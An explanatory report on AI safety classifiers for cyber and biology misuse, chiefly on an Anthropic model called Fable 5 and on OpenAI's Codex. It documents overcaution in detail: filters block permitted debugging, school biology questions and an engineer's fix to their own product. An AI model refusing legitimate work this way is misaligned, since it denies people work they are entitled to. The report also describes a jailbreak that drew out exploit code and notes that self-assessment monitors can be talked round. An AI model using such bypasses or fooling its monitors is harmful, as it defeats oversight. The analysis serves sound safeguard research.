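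Suppose a programmer pastes a crash report into Fable 5 and asks for a fix. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, separate classifiers check both the message and the model's reply in real time. Checking the reply matters because a harmless question can lead to a dangerous answer. A model might write an exploit to test its explanation of a crash, even though the programmer never asked for one.

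The classifiers are language models. Anthropic either gives a Claude model written instructions for spotting one kind of misuse or trains it further for that purpose, and it can run several classifiers at once. For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and the development of advanced AI. These classifiers are smaller than the main model, so checking every exchange takes less computing power, but they may misjudge code that the main model understands well.

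A classifier typically scores how likely a text is to belong to a category the company wants to block, then compares the score with a threshold. If the crash report scores 0.3 (an invented figure), a threshold of 0.5 lets it through and a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. The score depends on the rules and examples developers used to build the classifier. They choose the threshold separately, based on whether they would rather block too much or too little.

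When the classifier blocks a request to Fable in Anthropic's own apps, the most recent Opus model answers instead (Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched), and the app notifies the user of the switch. Blocked requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface (API) don't fall back to another model by default.

Opus has its own, narrower cyber filter. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists two kinds of blocked activity, those that are almost always malicious and riskier ones that defenders also need, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. A programmer whose debugging question triggers Fable's filter should therefore usually still get an answer from Opus, while someone asking for an exploit should be blocked again.

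Telling the user about a fallback also matters, because without a notice, a programmer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model failed or a safeguard interfered. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary written at launch, called the cyber and biology filters "quite sensitive" but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. It objected much more strongly to the safeguard on AI development, which at first made Fable's replies worse without any notice. Anthropic replaced that with a visible fallback two days later.

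### The four categories

Soon after Fable 5 returned from a suspension in the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts activities into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, tampering with logs, sabotaging a water or power system | Block |
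| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, breaking out of a virtual machine | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. A red team may need to evade a client's security software to find out whether anyone notices, and Anthropic acknowledges that defenders do this regularly. It prohibits the activity anyway because it thinks attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. For high-risk dual use activities, Anthropic thinks whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorization.

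The categories therefore don't follow the line between programming and hacking. Debugging is benign unless the program is malware, but taking malware apart to see how it works is also benign. These tasks can all involve the same debugger and much the same skill, so the classifier has to identify both the kind of program and what the user is trying to do to it.

One job can also include steps from several categories. A penetration tester hired by an online shop might list its endpoints (low-risk), read its logs (benign), and then use a flaw to get into a staff account (high-risk). A classifier that judges each message separately may allow the first two steps and block the third.

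Anthropic's cyber classifiers aren't meant to catch cheating in games, automated purchasing, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets or scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and doesn't consider others harmful.

### The safety margin

If Anthropic drew the boundary exactly between low-risk and high-risk requests, small errors would let some high-risk requests through. So it places the boundary well within the range of requests it would prefer to allow, and Fable answers only those that look very clearly safe.

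Anthropic widened this safety margin for Fable 5 so it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. Because Fable's underlying model is as capable as Mythos 5, a request that gets through by mistake can do more damage than it could on a weaker model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly." It could instead have kept the model from the public, as it had with Mythos Preview.

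The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on only one kind of request. If one moves a request just past the boundary, the user gets something from the safety margin, such as a routine security check, but not an exploit. Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. When Fable returned, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it.

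A wide margin helps much less against a user who disguises the subject completely, because the classifier may score the request as ordinary office work, which even a strict threshold would probably allow. Anthropic relies on other safeguards for such cases, including training the model to refuse and later reviewing how people have used it.

Anthropic can also narrow what a classifier blocks. It later revised Fable's biology classifier so that it "will trigger for many fewer benign biology-related requests," though the classifier still blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

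### The rule on finding vulnerabilities

Vulnerability discovery is especially hard to place in these categories because defenders depend on it and many attacks begin with it. Anthropic divides it by difficulty. It calls the search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find "high-uplift vulnerability finding", and Fable 5 should not help with it. Searching for easier ones is low-risk dual use.

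The reasoning is that if several public models can find a flaw, an attacker can use one of those, so blocking Fable mainly stops defenders from finding and fixing the flaw. If only Fable can find it, blocking the search denies attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic makes no such exemption for exploits and aims to block their automatic generation.

This policy is sensible, but a classifier has no good way to apply it, because nobody knows what Fable will find in a program when someone asks it to search. A search of a video library might turn up a missing length check that any model would notice, or a flaw like the sixteen-year-old one in FFmpeg. The request would be the same in both cases.

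Waiting for the model's answer is of limited help to the classifier, because models can recognize many flaws they couldn't have found. Testing whether another model could have found a flaw without help would require running that model on the same program, probably many times, since one failed search proves little. A classifier that has to decide while the user is waiting can't do that.

A classifier would have to rely on rough signs of difficulty, such as how much scrutiny the program has already had and whether the user wants an open-ended search or help with one suspicious function. These signs will sometimes be misleading. A small company's code can contain a very subtle flaw, and a student looking at a famous browser may only want to understand an old, well-known one.

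What a classifier should block also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging tool that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, and no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a large advantage. Finding it today would give the attacker nothing, because every scanner detects it. A classifier trained on what public models could find in June would be out of date by December.

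### Why Fable 5 disappeared for nearly three weeks

By the time Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. This made it urgent to find out what other models could do.

After learning of the report, the US government applied export controls on June 12 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

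Meanwhile, Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that had been blocked as a safety margin.

If that is right, finding these flaws was low-risk under Anthropic's own rule. But Anthropic's post doesn't specify how much help the other models had. If the testers told them where to look, the results may overstate how close the weaker models were to Fable.

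Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which now blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. This change led to more false positives in ordinary coding. What gets blocked therefore depends partly on what a government will tolerate, as well as on how much an answer would help an attacker.

### Three ordinary requests

The categories are harder to apply to real messages than they look in a table. Suppose a user pastes in a crash report and writes, "Fix this bug." Fable should help, because debugging and repairing known flaws are both on the benign list. But it might block the request if the report describes corrupted memory, because people who want exploits use the same vocabulary.

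The message doesn't show whether the user maintains the program. Someone planning an attack could paste in the same public report, ignore the fix and keep the model's explanation of what went wrong. Helping still seems right, because it gives a maintainer a finished repair but an attacker only the first part of an exploit.

A request to write a test for a published vulnerability is harder to classify. Asking about historical vulnerabilities is benign and exploit development is high-risk, but a regression test can be the same file as a proof of concept. A test that calls a function inside the program and expects an error message probably comes from a maintainer. Code that contacts another machine, or tries to do something useful to an attacker after crashing the program, is more suspicious.

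But a short file that only triggers the flaw contains neither clue. It is a test if the user runs it on their own copy of the program, but it may be an attack if they run it on the computer of someone who hasn't installed the update. Adding "for our test suite" to the request doesn't show how the file will be used, because anyone can write that. Fable's newer classifier may well be stricter about such requests, since the code in Amazon's report also demonstrated a flaw.

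A request to "check my own site for weaknesses" could fall into any of three categories. Reviewing the site's firewall settings is benign, scanning it from outside is low-risk, and trying to break into it is high-risk. The user may not know which they want, so the commands the model is about to run might be a better basis for classification than the request itself.

The only evidence of ownership in that request is the word "my." Ownership also isn't the same as authorization. A contractor can have permission to attack a client's site, while someone who owns a site on a shared server may have no right to attack the server. A coding assistant has slightly more evidence if the user's folder contains the site's source code, but that code might be public or stolen. Better proof would have to come from outside the conversation, such as the user putting a particular file on the site when asked.

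### How OpenAI filters coding requests

OpenAI deals with some of this uncertainty by looking at more than one request. Its design for GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model from early 2026, starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether content is about cybersecurity. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 90 percent of such content. Anything caught goes to a second, slower model, which reasons about how dangerous it is.

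The second model resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads a written policy and decides whether a text violates it. OpenAI warns that this kind of model can take a lot of time and computing power, which is presumably why a filter that needs less of both comes first. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. It lists a similar monitor for GPT‑5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, so the approach isn't limited to coding products.

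The cyber policy has three main categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and having the model hunt for vulnerabilities by itself. Harmful actions include stealing data, running malware or causing damage on other people's systems without permission. The monitor covers the user's prompts and the model's replies and attempted tool calls.

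OpenAI and Anthropic agree about a good deal but classify some activities differently. Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering as benign, while OpenAI includes it among the activities for which security professionals may need its trusted access program. Both companies have thought hard about the subject, so their disagreement suggests that the boundary is partly a matter of judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that even experts who share its definitions may label borderline cases differently.

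The consequences of a flag have changed several times. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for GPT‑5.3‑Codex, describes sending suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT‑5.2. OpenAI planned to replace checks on whole accounts with checks on single requests in most cases. According to a later OpenAI help page, from GPT‑5.6 on the system can pause a reply for an extra check, then either continue or show the message "This content can't be shown." The user may also be able to retry on a weaker model, but this control doesn't switch models automatically.

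Account history still matters. If someone sends many risky-looking requests, the extra checks can temporarily apply to everything they ask, including questions unrelated to security, so a penetration tester might wait longer for help with a spreadsheet. For the most capable cyber models in the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a heavier penalty, temporary loss of access. If a company serves many customers through one account without giving each a separate identifier, one customer's behavior can cut off all of them.

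According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also trained Astra itself to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt and get different answers, even if neither has applied for special access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch OpenAI limited Astra to defensive security tasks, such as secure code review, and blocked exploit creation.

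A record of past requests can supply some context that a single message lacks. Someone who has worked on one shop's code for six months and then asks for a security check probably has permission. But professional penetration testers often move between clients and ask about exploits every day, so their records may look a lot like an attacker's. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and expects it to flag some important and valuable uses.

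A classifier can also miss an attack in which every request looks innocent. OpenAI warns that an attacker might split a complex campaign into small steps that each count as low-risk. A classifier that judges the steps separately could allow them all.

### Judging the conversation afterward

In October 2026 Anthropic described a monitor that considers the whole conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, in which the main model does the judging. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

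Having the model that just processed a conversation also check it takes little computation because the intermediate results are still in memory. The model only has to read the new instruction and write a few words, whereas a separate classifier would have to read everything again. The check adds less than 2 percent to computation, compared with nearly a quarter for some traditional classifiers, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

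The same article describes how Anthropic trained Claude to do this. Mythos Preview read the safety rules and wrote example assessments of sample conversations. Anthropic trained Claude to imitate only the assessments, so that it wouldn't also learn from the harmful conversations. Anthropic then trained Claude in simulations that rewarded it for, among other things, identifying the right kind of harm and giving the case about the same priority as Mythos Preview did.

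Self-assessment runs out of the user's sight and doesn't block anything. Anthropic tried it as a real-time filter, but it only modestly reduced attackers' success, because they could see which message was blocked and reword it. Each night the system groups the flags by organization, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team. This can stop a long campaign but comes too late if the attacker needed only one answer.

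Judging whole conversations should help catch attackers who split a campaign into small steps, at least when the steps are in the same conversation. It may also catch misuse that no classifier specifically covers. In September 2026, Anthropic used it to find a group that was automating romance and investment scams with Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

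The main objection to self-assessment is that the model is judging itself. O'Shei points out that a prompt that persuades Claude to help with an attack may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless (*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, 2026). A separate classifier understands less, but the user hasn't spent the conversation trying to persuade it. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't override, and Anthropic presents it as one layer among several.

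Monitoring across many requests also requires storing the conversations, and some business customers don't allow Anthropic to store theirs. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers that entered public testing in November. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

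## How often legitimate work is blocked

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that their filters block some legitimate work, but the amount is hard to estimate because the published figures measure different things. Even if a filter rarely blocks the average user, nearly all of its blocks can be mistakes.

### False positives, detection and precision

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, and its detection rate is the share of harmful requests it blocks. The likelihood that a block was justified is a separate measure called precision, which is the share of blocked requests that were harmful.

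Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The top of the fraction is the harmful requests that the classifier blocks, and the bottom adds the legitimate ones it blocks by mistake.

In an invented example, one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95 percent of harmful sessions and 1 percent of legitimate ones. Out of a million sessions, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate sessions. Only 0.94 percent of the 10,094 blocked sessions are harmful, so the classifier blocks about 105 legitimate sessions for each harmful one.

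Even if every harmful session were caught, still only about 1 percent of blocks would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

When a filter has low precision, a block is very weak evidence that the user was doing anything wrong. The filter might still be worth using. Interrupting 1 percent of legitimate sessions might be reasonable if it stops 95 percent of attacks and the attacks are bad enough.

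The base rate also depends on which requests we count. Attackers may be very rare among all users but much more common among people asking for exploits. If one such request in 100 is harmful, the same classifier has a precision of 49 percent.

Companies can block less legitimate work by screening in stages. On Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic first runs a probe, a small program that reads the main model's internal activity, on all traffic. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model for a closer look. Anthropic explains that the first stage can tolerate more false positives because a flag only leads to a second check. If the first stage flags 10 percent of legitimate sessions and the second wrongly blocks 5 percent of those, the system wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of legitimate sessions. But an attack gets through if either stage misses it,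 so two stages that each catch 97 percent of the attacks they see will together catch about 94 percent.

### Why overlap sets a floor

Unless harmful and legitimate requests look quite different, a classifier that blocks most of the harmful ones will also block many of the legitimate ones.

Suppose the scores of legitimate and harmful requests form two equally wide bell curves, with harmful requests scoring higher on average. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, determines what share of legitimate requests the company must block to catch a given share of harmful ones.

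| Distance between the averages | Legitimate requests blocked to catch 80% of harmful ones | To catch 95% | To catch 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 standard deviations | 12% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.08% | 1% | 5% |

To catch 95 percent of harmful requests, the threshold has to be about 1.64 standard deviations below their average score. If the harmful and legitimate averages are three standard deviations apart, the threshold is 1.36 standard deviations above the legitimate average, and about 9 percent of legitimate requests are caught too.

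Better training examples, or a classifier that is better at analyzing code, can move the averages further apart. In the earlier example, where half of the blocks were correct, the averages would need to be about 5.4 standard deviations apart.

Real scores won't follow bell curves, because most requests to a coding assistant have nothing to do with attacks and will score near zero. A small group, such as requests for a test that triggers a security flaw, will look almost exactly like what an attacker would send.

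Suppose that 5 percent of legitimate requests and 20 percent of harmful ones belong to a group that nobody could tell apart by reading them, and that the classifier sorts everything else perfectly. It can then catch 80 percent of harmful requests without blocking any legitimate ones. To catch 95 percent, it has to block three quarters of the indistinguishable group, including 3.75 percent of all legitimate requests. Doing better requires information from outside the text, such as who is asking.

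By contrast, Anthropic reports that its nuclear weapons classifier detected 94.8 percent of harmful queries with no false positives in an early test on synthetic conversations. Few people need to ask anything close to a weapons question at work, whereas programmers routinely discuss crashes and memory errors. But synthetic conversations may not reflect real use, because real users phrase things in ways that test designers don't expect. Even if a test produced no false positives in 300 harmless conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent.

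### Which blocks count as mistakes

The false positive rate also depends on what a company considers a mistake. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block." Under that definition, blocking a penetration tester who has a signed contract is not a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block penetration testing on Fable no matter who asks.

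Low-risk requests that fall within the safety margin are harder to count. Anthropic blocks them deliberately, though it would prefer to allow many of them.

These definitions can produce very different rates for the same filter. Suppose security workers send 1,000 legitimate requests: 600 for benign tasks such as debugging, 200 for low-risk tasks and 200 for authorized penetration testing. If the filter blocks 5 percent of the benign requests, half of the low-risk ones and all of the penetration testing, it blocks 330 requests. The false positive rate is 5 percent if we count only benign tasks, but 33 percent if we count everything the workers had permission to do.

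The broader definition is the better measure of how much legitimate work a filter stops. Anthropic mostly reports improvements under the narrower one, which is better for judging whether the classifier follows its instructions.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has published several figures on its public Fable models and their monitoring, but none is the false positive rate for legitimate security work.

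| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June | Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions in which any safeguard triggered, on any topic |
| August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks on Fable 5 after an update |
| September | About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session on Fable 5.1, compared with Fable 5 |
| October | 1% | False positives from self-assessment, judged against another classifier |
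| November | About 60% fewer | Cyber blocks on Fable 5.2, compared with Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic gave the June figure as an average in its launch announcement. The figure includes correct blocks, so The Hacker News (2026) describes it as an upper bound on total disruption rather than a false positive rate. It also predates July's stricter classifier, and Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests that classifier would flag.

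The figure counts sessions, and a session can contain a single question or hundreds of exchanges. If a filter wrongly blocks one exchange in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 5 percent of sessions with 50 exchanges and 39 percent of those with 500. Mistakes will actually cluster in sessions about sensitive subjects, so the share of interrupted sessions should rise less steeply with length. Still, a filter has many more chances to make a mistake when a programmer leaves an AI agent working on a large project than when someone asks for a recipe.

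*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an older Anthropic system refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, and that this refusal rate and the system's computing demands limited how practical it was to use. At the invented base rate of one in 10,000, at most 100 of every 3,800 refusals would be correct.

The September improvement came partly from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users could now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. According to the system card, this applies only to source code. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because Anthropic thinks attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The rule change would have reduced blocking even if the filter had become no better at telling attackers from defenders.

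Anthropic gives the same figure, 60 percent, for the drop in cyber false positives and in all cyber interventions per Claude Code session. If the filter still catches as many attacks as before, nearly all the earlier interventions must have been false positives, as we would expect from the base-rate calculation. However, the two figures may not cover exactly the same users.

In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1's filters caught essentially all the harmful cyber requests.

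To measure how often defensive work is wrongly blocked, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5. In a separate test of defensive searches for vulnerabilities, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 5.

The defensive coding test is closer to what developers need to know than an average over all sessions, but it probably makes the filter look somewhat better than it is. A session in which a maintainer fixes a flaw and then writes a test that triggers it might not count as "purely defensive," although all of it is legitimate. The language model that labels the sessions may also make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. People who had already given up on using Claude for security work wouldn't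 be in the sample.

Pogorelec reports that total blocks fell by about 55 percent with Fable 5.2 in early testing across Anthropic's chat, coding and office products, and biology blocks fell by about 40 percent. If cybersecurity and biology accounted for nearly all the blocks, these figures imply that roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

Two successive cuts of 60 percent would leave 16 percent of the original cyber blocks. This estimate is rough because the September figure covers Claude Code and the November one covers more products. It also doesn't give an absolute rate, because Anthropic hasn't said what share of Fable 5 sessions originally had a cyber block.

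The October figure is for self-assessment, in which Claude judges its own conversations afterward. Zhang and colleagues report that it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. They also used the stronger classifier to identify false positives, so when both systems wrongly flag a penetration tester, the result counts as a success. An attack that self-assessment catches but the stronger classifier misses counts as a false positive.

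Self-assessment doesn't block anyone, so its false positives mostly take up reviewers' time. But a false positive rate of 1 percent means 10,000 mistaken flags per million legitimate conversations. That is far too many to read carefully, so the priority scores matter a great deal.

### What independent testers found

People who test AI models ran into Fable 5's filters as soon as it came out, because many benchmarks include questions about science or security. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results from before the June suspension.

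The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. The model refused about 35 percent of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. A chart in the article shows a 100 percent fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

Vals AI, another testing firm, scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused and once with each refusal counted as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, at 75.14 percent with the fallback and 74.92 percent without it. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 fell from 93.18 percent and second place to 55.56 percent and 94th place. The gap of almost 38 points comes from questions that the filter blocked and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filter must have blocked at least that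 share of the test. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Fallback therefore hides a lot of blocking when the weaker model can also do the task. The score with fallback is a poor measure of how often the filter intervened, though a user who only sees a correct answer may not mind.

The safeguards' effect on programming tasks is easier to see with Fable 5.1, because Anthropic also published a score for Mythos 5.1, the same model without the stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. When the filter blocked Fable 5.1 on a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 took over. The filter probably intervened on more than 5 percent of tasks, since Opus 4.8 will have completed some of the blocked ones and Mythos 5.1 would have failed others anyway. Part of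 the gap could also be chance, because two runs of the same model rarely get the same score.

These results show that blocking can affect serious programming work, but they don't measure how often it happens to real users. Benchmark designers choose unusually hard and varied tasks, and a few security problems in a set of 100 can move the score by several points.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test that used only harmless questions. The tester took 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models, and asked Fable 5 for the letter of the right answer. Its safety classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36 percent, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

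| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter evidently reacted to biology as a subject, since it blocked school biology more often than virology, which is much more closely connected to dangerous pathogens.

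The result for computer security is more encouraging, but it comes from only 15 questions, and zero blocks out of 15 would be compatible with a true block rate of up to about 18 percent. Exam questions also test knowledge of security, while a programmer's request usually includes code, error messages and commands to run. So the result suggests that the cyber filter doesn't block questions just for being about security, but it doesn't show how often the filter blocks real work.

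The overall rate of 36 percent means little because it depends on which subjects the tester picked. The test also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample.

Its biology results are also out of date, because Anthropic updated that filter in August. Anthropic expected users to notice the biggest difference in everyday health and educational questions. The filters had already changed within days of the launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on a Wednesday and got a normal answer later that week. Any outside measurement of a filter like this can quickly go out of date, because the company can change the filter without releasing a new model or telling anyone.

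### Older research on refusals

Researchers were studying models' excessive caution about security before companies added separate filters. CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark from Meta, introduced a "false refusal rate," the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding security requests that a model declines. Many of the models tested answered most of these requests while still refusing most of the harmful ones.

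That result is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from testing early 2024 models on short written prompts, while a programmer in 2026 may give an agent an entire codebase and let it run commands for hours. Refusals by commercial models also now come mostly from the providers' filters, as Saebo and colleagues found.

Campbell and colleagues' 2026 work on defensive refusal bias is more relevant. They found that models tend to refuse authorized requests from defenders when the requests use the same language as an attack. A classifier trained on examples of attacks could easily develop the same bias.

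Rates from such benchmarks will usually be much higher than a company's average over real traffic. Both figures can be correct, because researchers deliberately collect legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. They would learn nothing about the filter from recipes and spreadsheet questions. A benchmark can show which kinds of legitimate request get blocked, but not how often people send them.

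### Where the mistakes cluster

False positives seem most common where ordinary programming uses the same terms or actions as an attack. Debugging is the clearest example, and Anthropic singled it out in its warning about the July classifier.

Filters can also block defensive work. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filter now triggers less often on activities including secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities, responding to break-ins and configuring defenses. All of these require a user to describe an attack in some detail. Someone fixing a flaw has to explain what an attacker could do with it, and someone cleaning up after a break-in may have to paste in the intruder's commands.

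According to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French programming site Developpez.com, security researchers complained that simple tasks such as code analysis regularly set off Fable 5's filters. They thought the filters were reacting to keywords. Such complaints show which tasks cause problems, but they can't be used to estimate how often legitimate work is blocked, because people rarely report requests that go through.

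Safeguards sometimes mistake an agent's legitimate actions for malicious ones. In July 2026, a fault in the safeguards on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made them treat ordinary code uploads as data theft. Programmers constantly upload code to share it, back it up or update a website, and a thief copying a company's code to an outside server may use much the same commands.

The difference between data theft and an ordinary upload is whether the owner of the code agreed to it, which the commands don't show. The destination doesn't show this either, because Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes sending stolen data out through well-known services such as cloud providers, which legitimate programmers also use. Uploading code is one of the most common actions in software development, so a small error in a filter for data theft can affect people whose work has no connection with security.

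Fable 5.1 probably also blocks a lot of legitimate work on compiled programs, though Anthropic wouldn't count most of these blocks as mistakes. A company may need to check for flaws in an old program whose source code it has lost, or in a product whose maker won't share the code. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to do this, but Fable 5.1 blocks it anyway.

### Why an average hides the problem

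If mistakes cluster in certain kinds of work, an average over all users will greatly understate the rate for people who do that work. *Claude Fable 5*, a post by the penetration-testing company CovertSwarm, makes this point about the June figure. A typical office worker would hardly notice a 5 percent rate, but the sessions that get blocked are a security worker's main work.

A filter that blocks just under 5 percent of sessions on average could still block every session for a group that makes up 4 percent of the total. The invented figures below show a less extreme case.

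| Group | Share of all sessions | Sessions blocked within the group | Contribution to the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security professionals | 1% | 80% | 0.8 points |
| Developers of security-related code | 4% | 25% | 1.0 points |
| Other programmers | 35% | 2% | 0.7 points |
| Everyone else | 60% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| All users | 100% | 3.1% | 3.1 points |

The company could truthfully report that its safeguards trigger in about 3 percent of sessions even if a developer who works on login systems, web browsers or the code that opens image files would be blocked in one session out of four. That would make the model hard for the developer to rely on, even though they may never have tried to attack anything.

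Improvements can be just as uneven. In this example, security professionals account for only about a quarter of blocks, so the company could cut total blocks by 60 percent without reducing theirs at all. Something similar could have happened with Fable 5.1, which interrupted secure coding less often but still blocked penetration testing and exploit development by design.

A block rate for each kind of work would be much more useful to a company deciding whether to buy access to a model. The company's developers could look up debugging, code review or security testing and see roughly how often their work would be blocked. Anthropic has begun to do this by testing defensive coding separately on Fable 5.1. The same test for people who work on security-related code all day and for authorized penetration testers would also help.

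## What blocking costs and what it prevents

A block rate measures how often a filter interrupts people, but not how much each interruption matters. A blocked programmer might lose a minute rewording a question or give up and leave a flaw in place, while an attacker might abandon the attack or switch to another model.

### An engineer blocked while securing a product

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a senior product engineer's angry account of one block. In November 2026 the engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project of their own. It found an oversight that a single line of code could fix, and the engineer told it to go ahead. Then the safeguards stopped the work.

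The engineer could apply for an exemption, but objected to waiting several days, handing over an identity document and letting Anthropic retain the data. An older Claude model was also available, but the engineer complained that it still hindered this kind of work. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and modify) from the Chinese company Z.ai, on servers in the EU. GLM 5.3 proved that the flaw was real, helped fix it and checked that the fix worked.

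The post doesn't specify which request triggered the block. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the post doesn't name the Claude model either. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows people to test systems they own, so the filter blocked work that the policy permits.

A senior engineer can presumably write a one-line fix by hand. Proving that the flaw existed and that the fix had removed it was harder, because that requires a test much like a proof of concept.

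As far as anyone can tell, the block prevented nothing. The engineer wasn't an attacker, and an attacker could have used GLM 5.3 too. The product ended up secure only because the engineer was annoyed enough to set up a second model. Someone with less time or knowledge might have stopped at the error message.

### Who else pays

Security teams can lose access to the better model for much of their daily work. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried Fable 5 when it came out in June. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system sent his routine incident response, detection and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8, though none of them involves attacking anyone. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a similar experience from Varin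 Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai, who found that terms defenders use every day, such as "CVE", the label for a published vulnerability, often triggered the fallback.

Both men were describing the first version of the filter, which Anthropic has since relaxed. Lee still got answers, so his loss was the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on forensic work, which could be large or close to zero.

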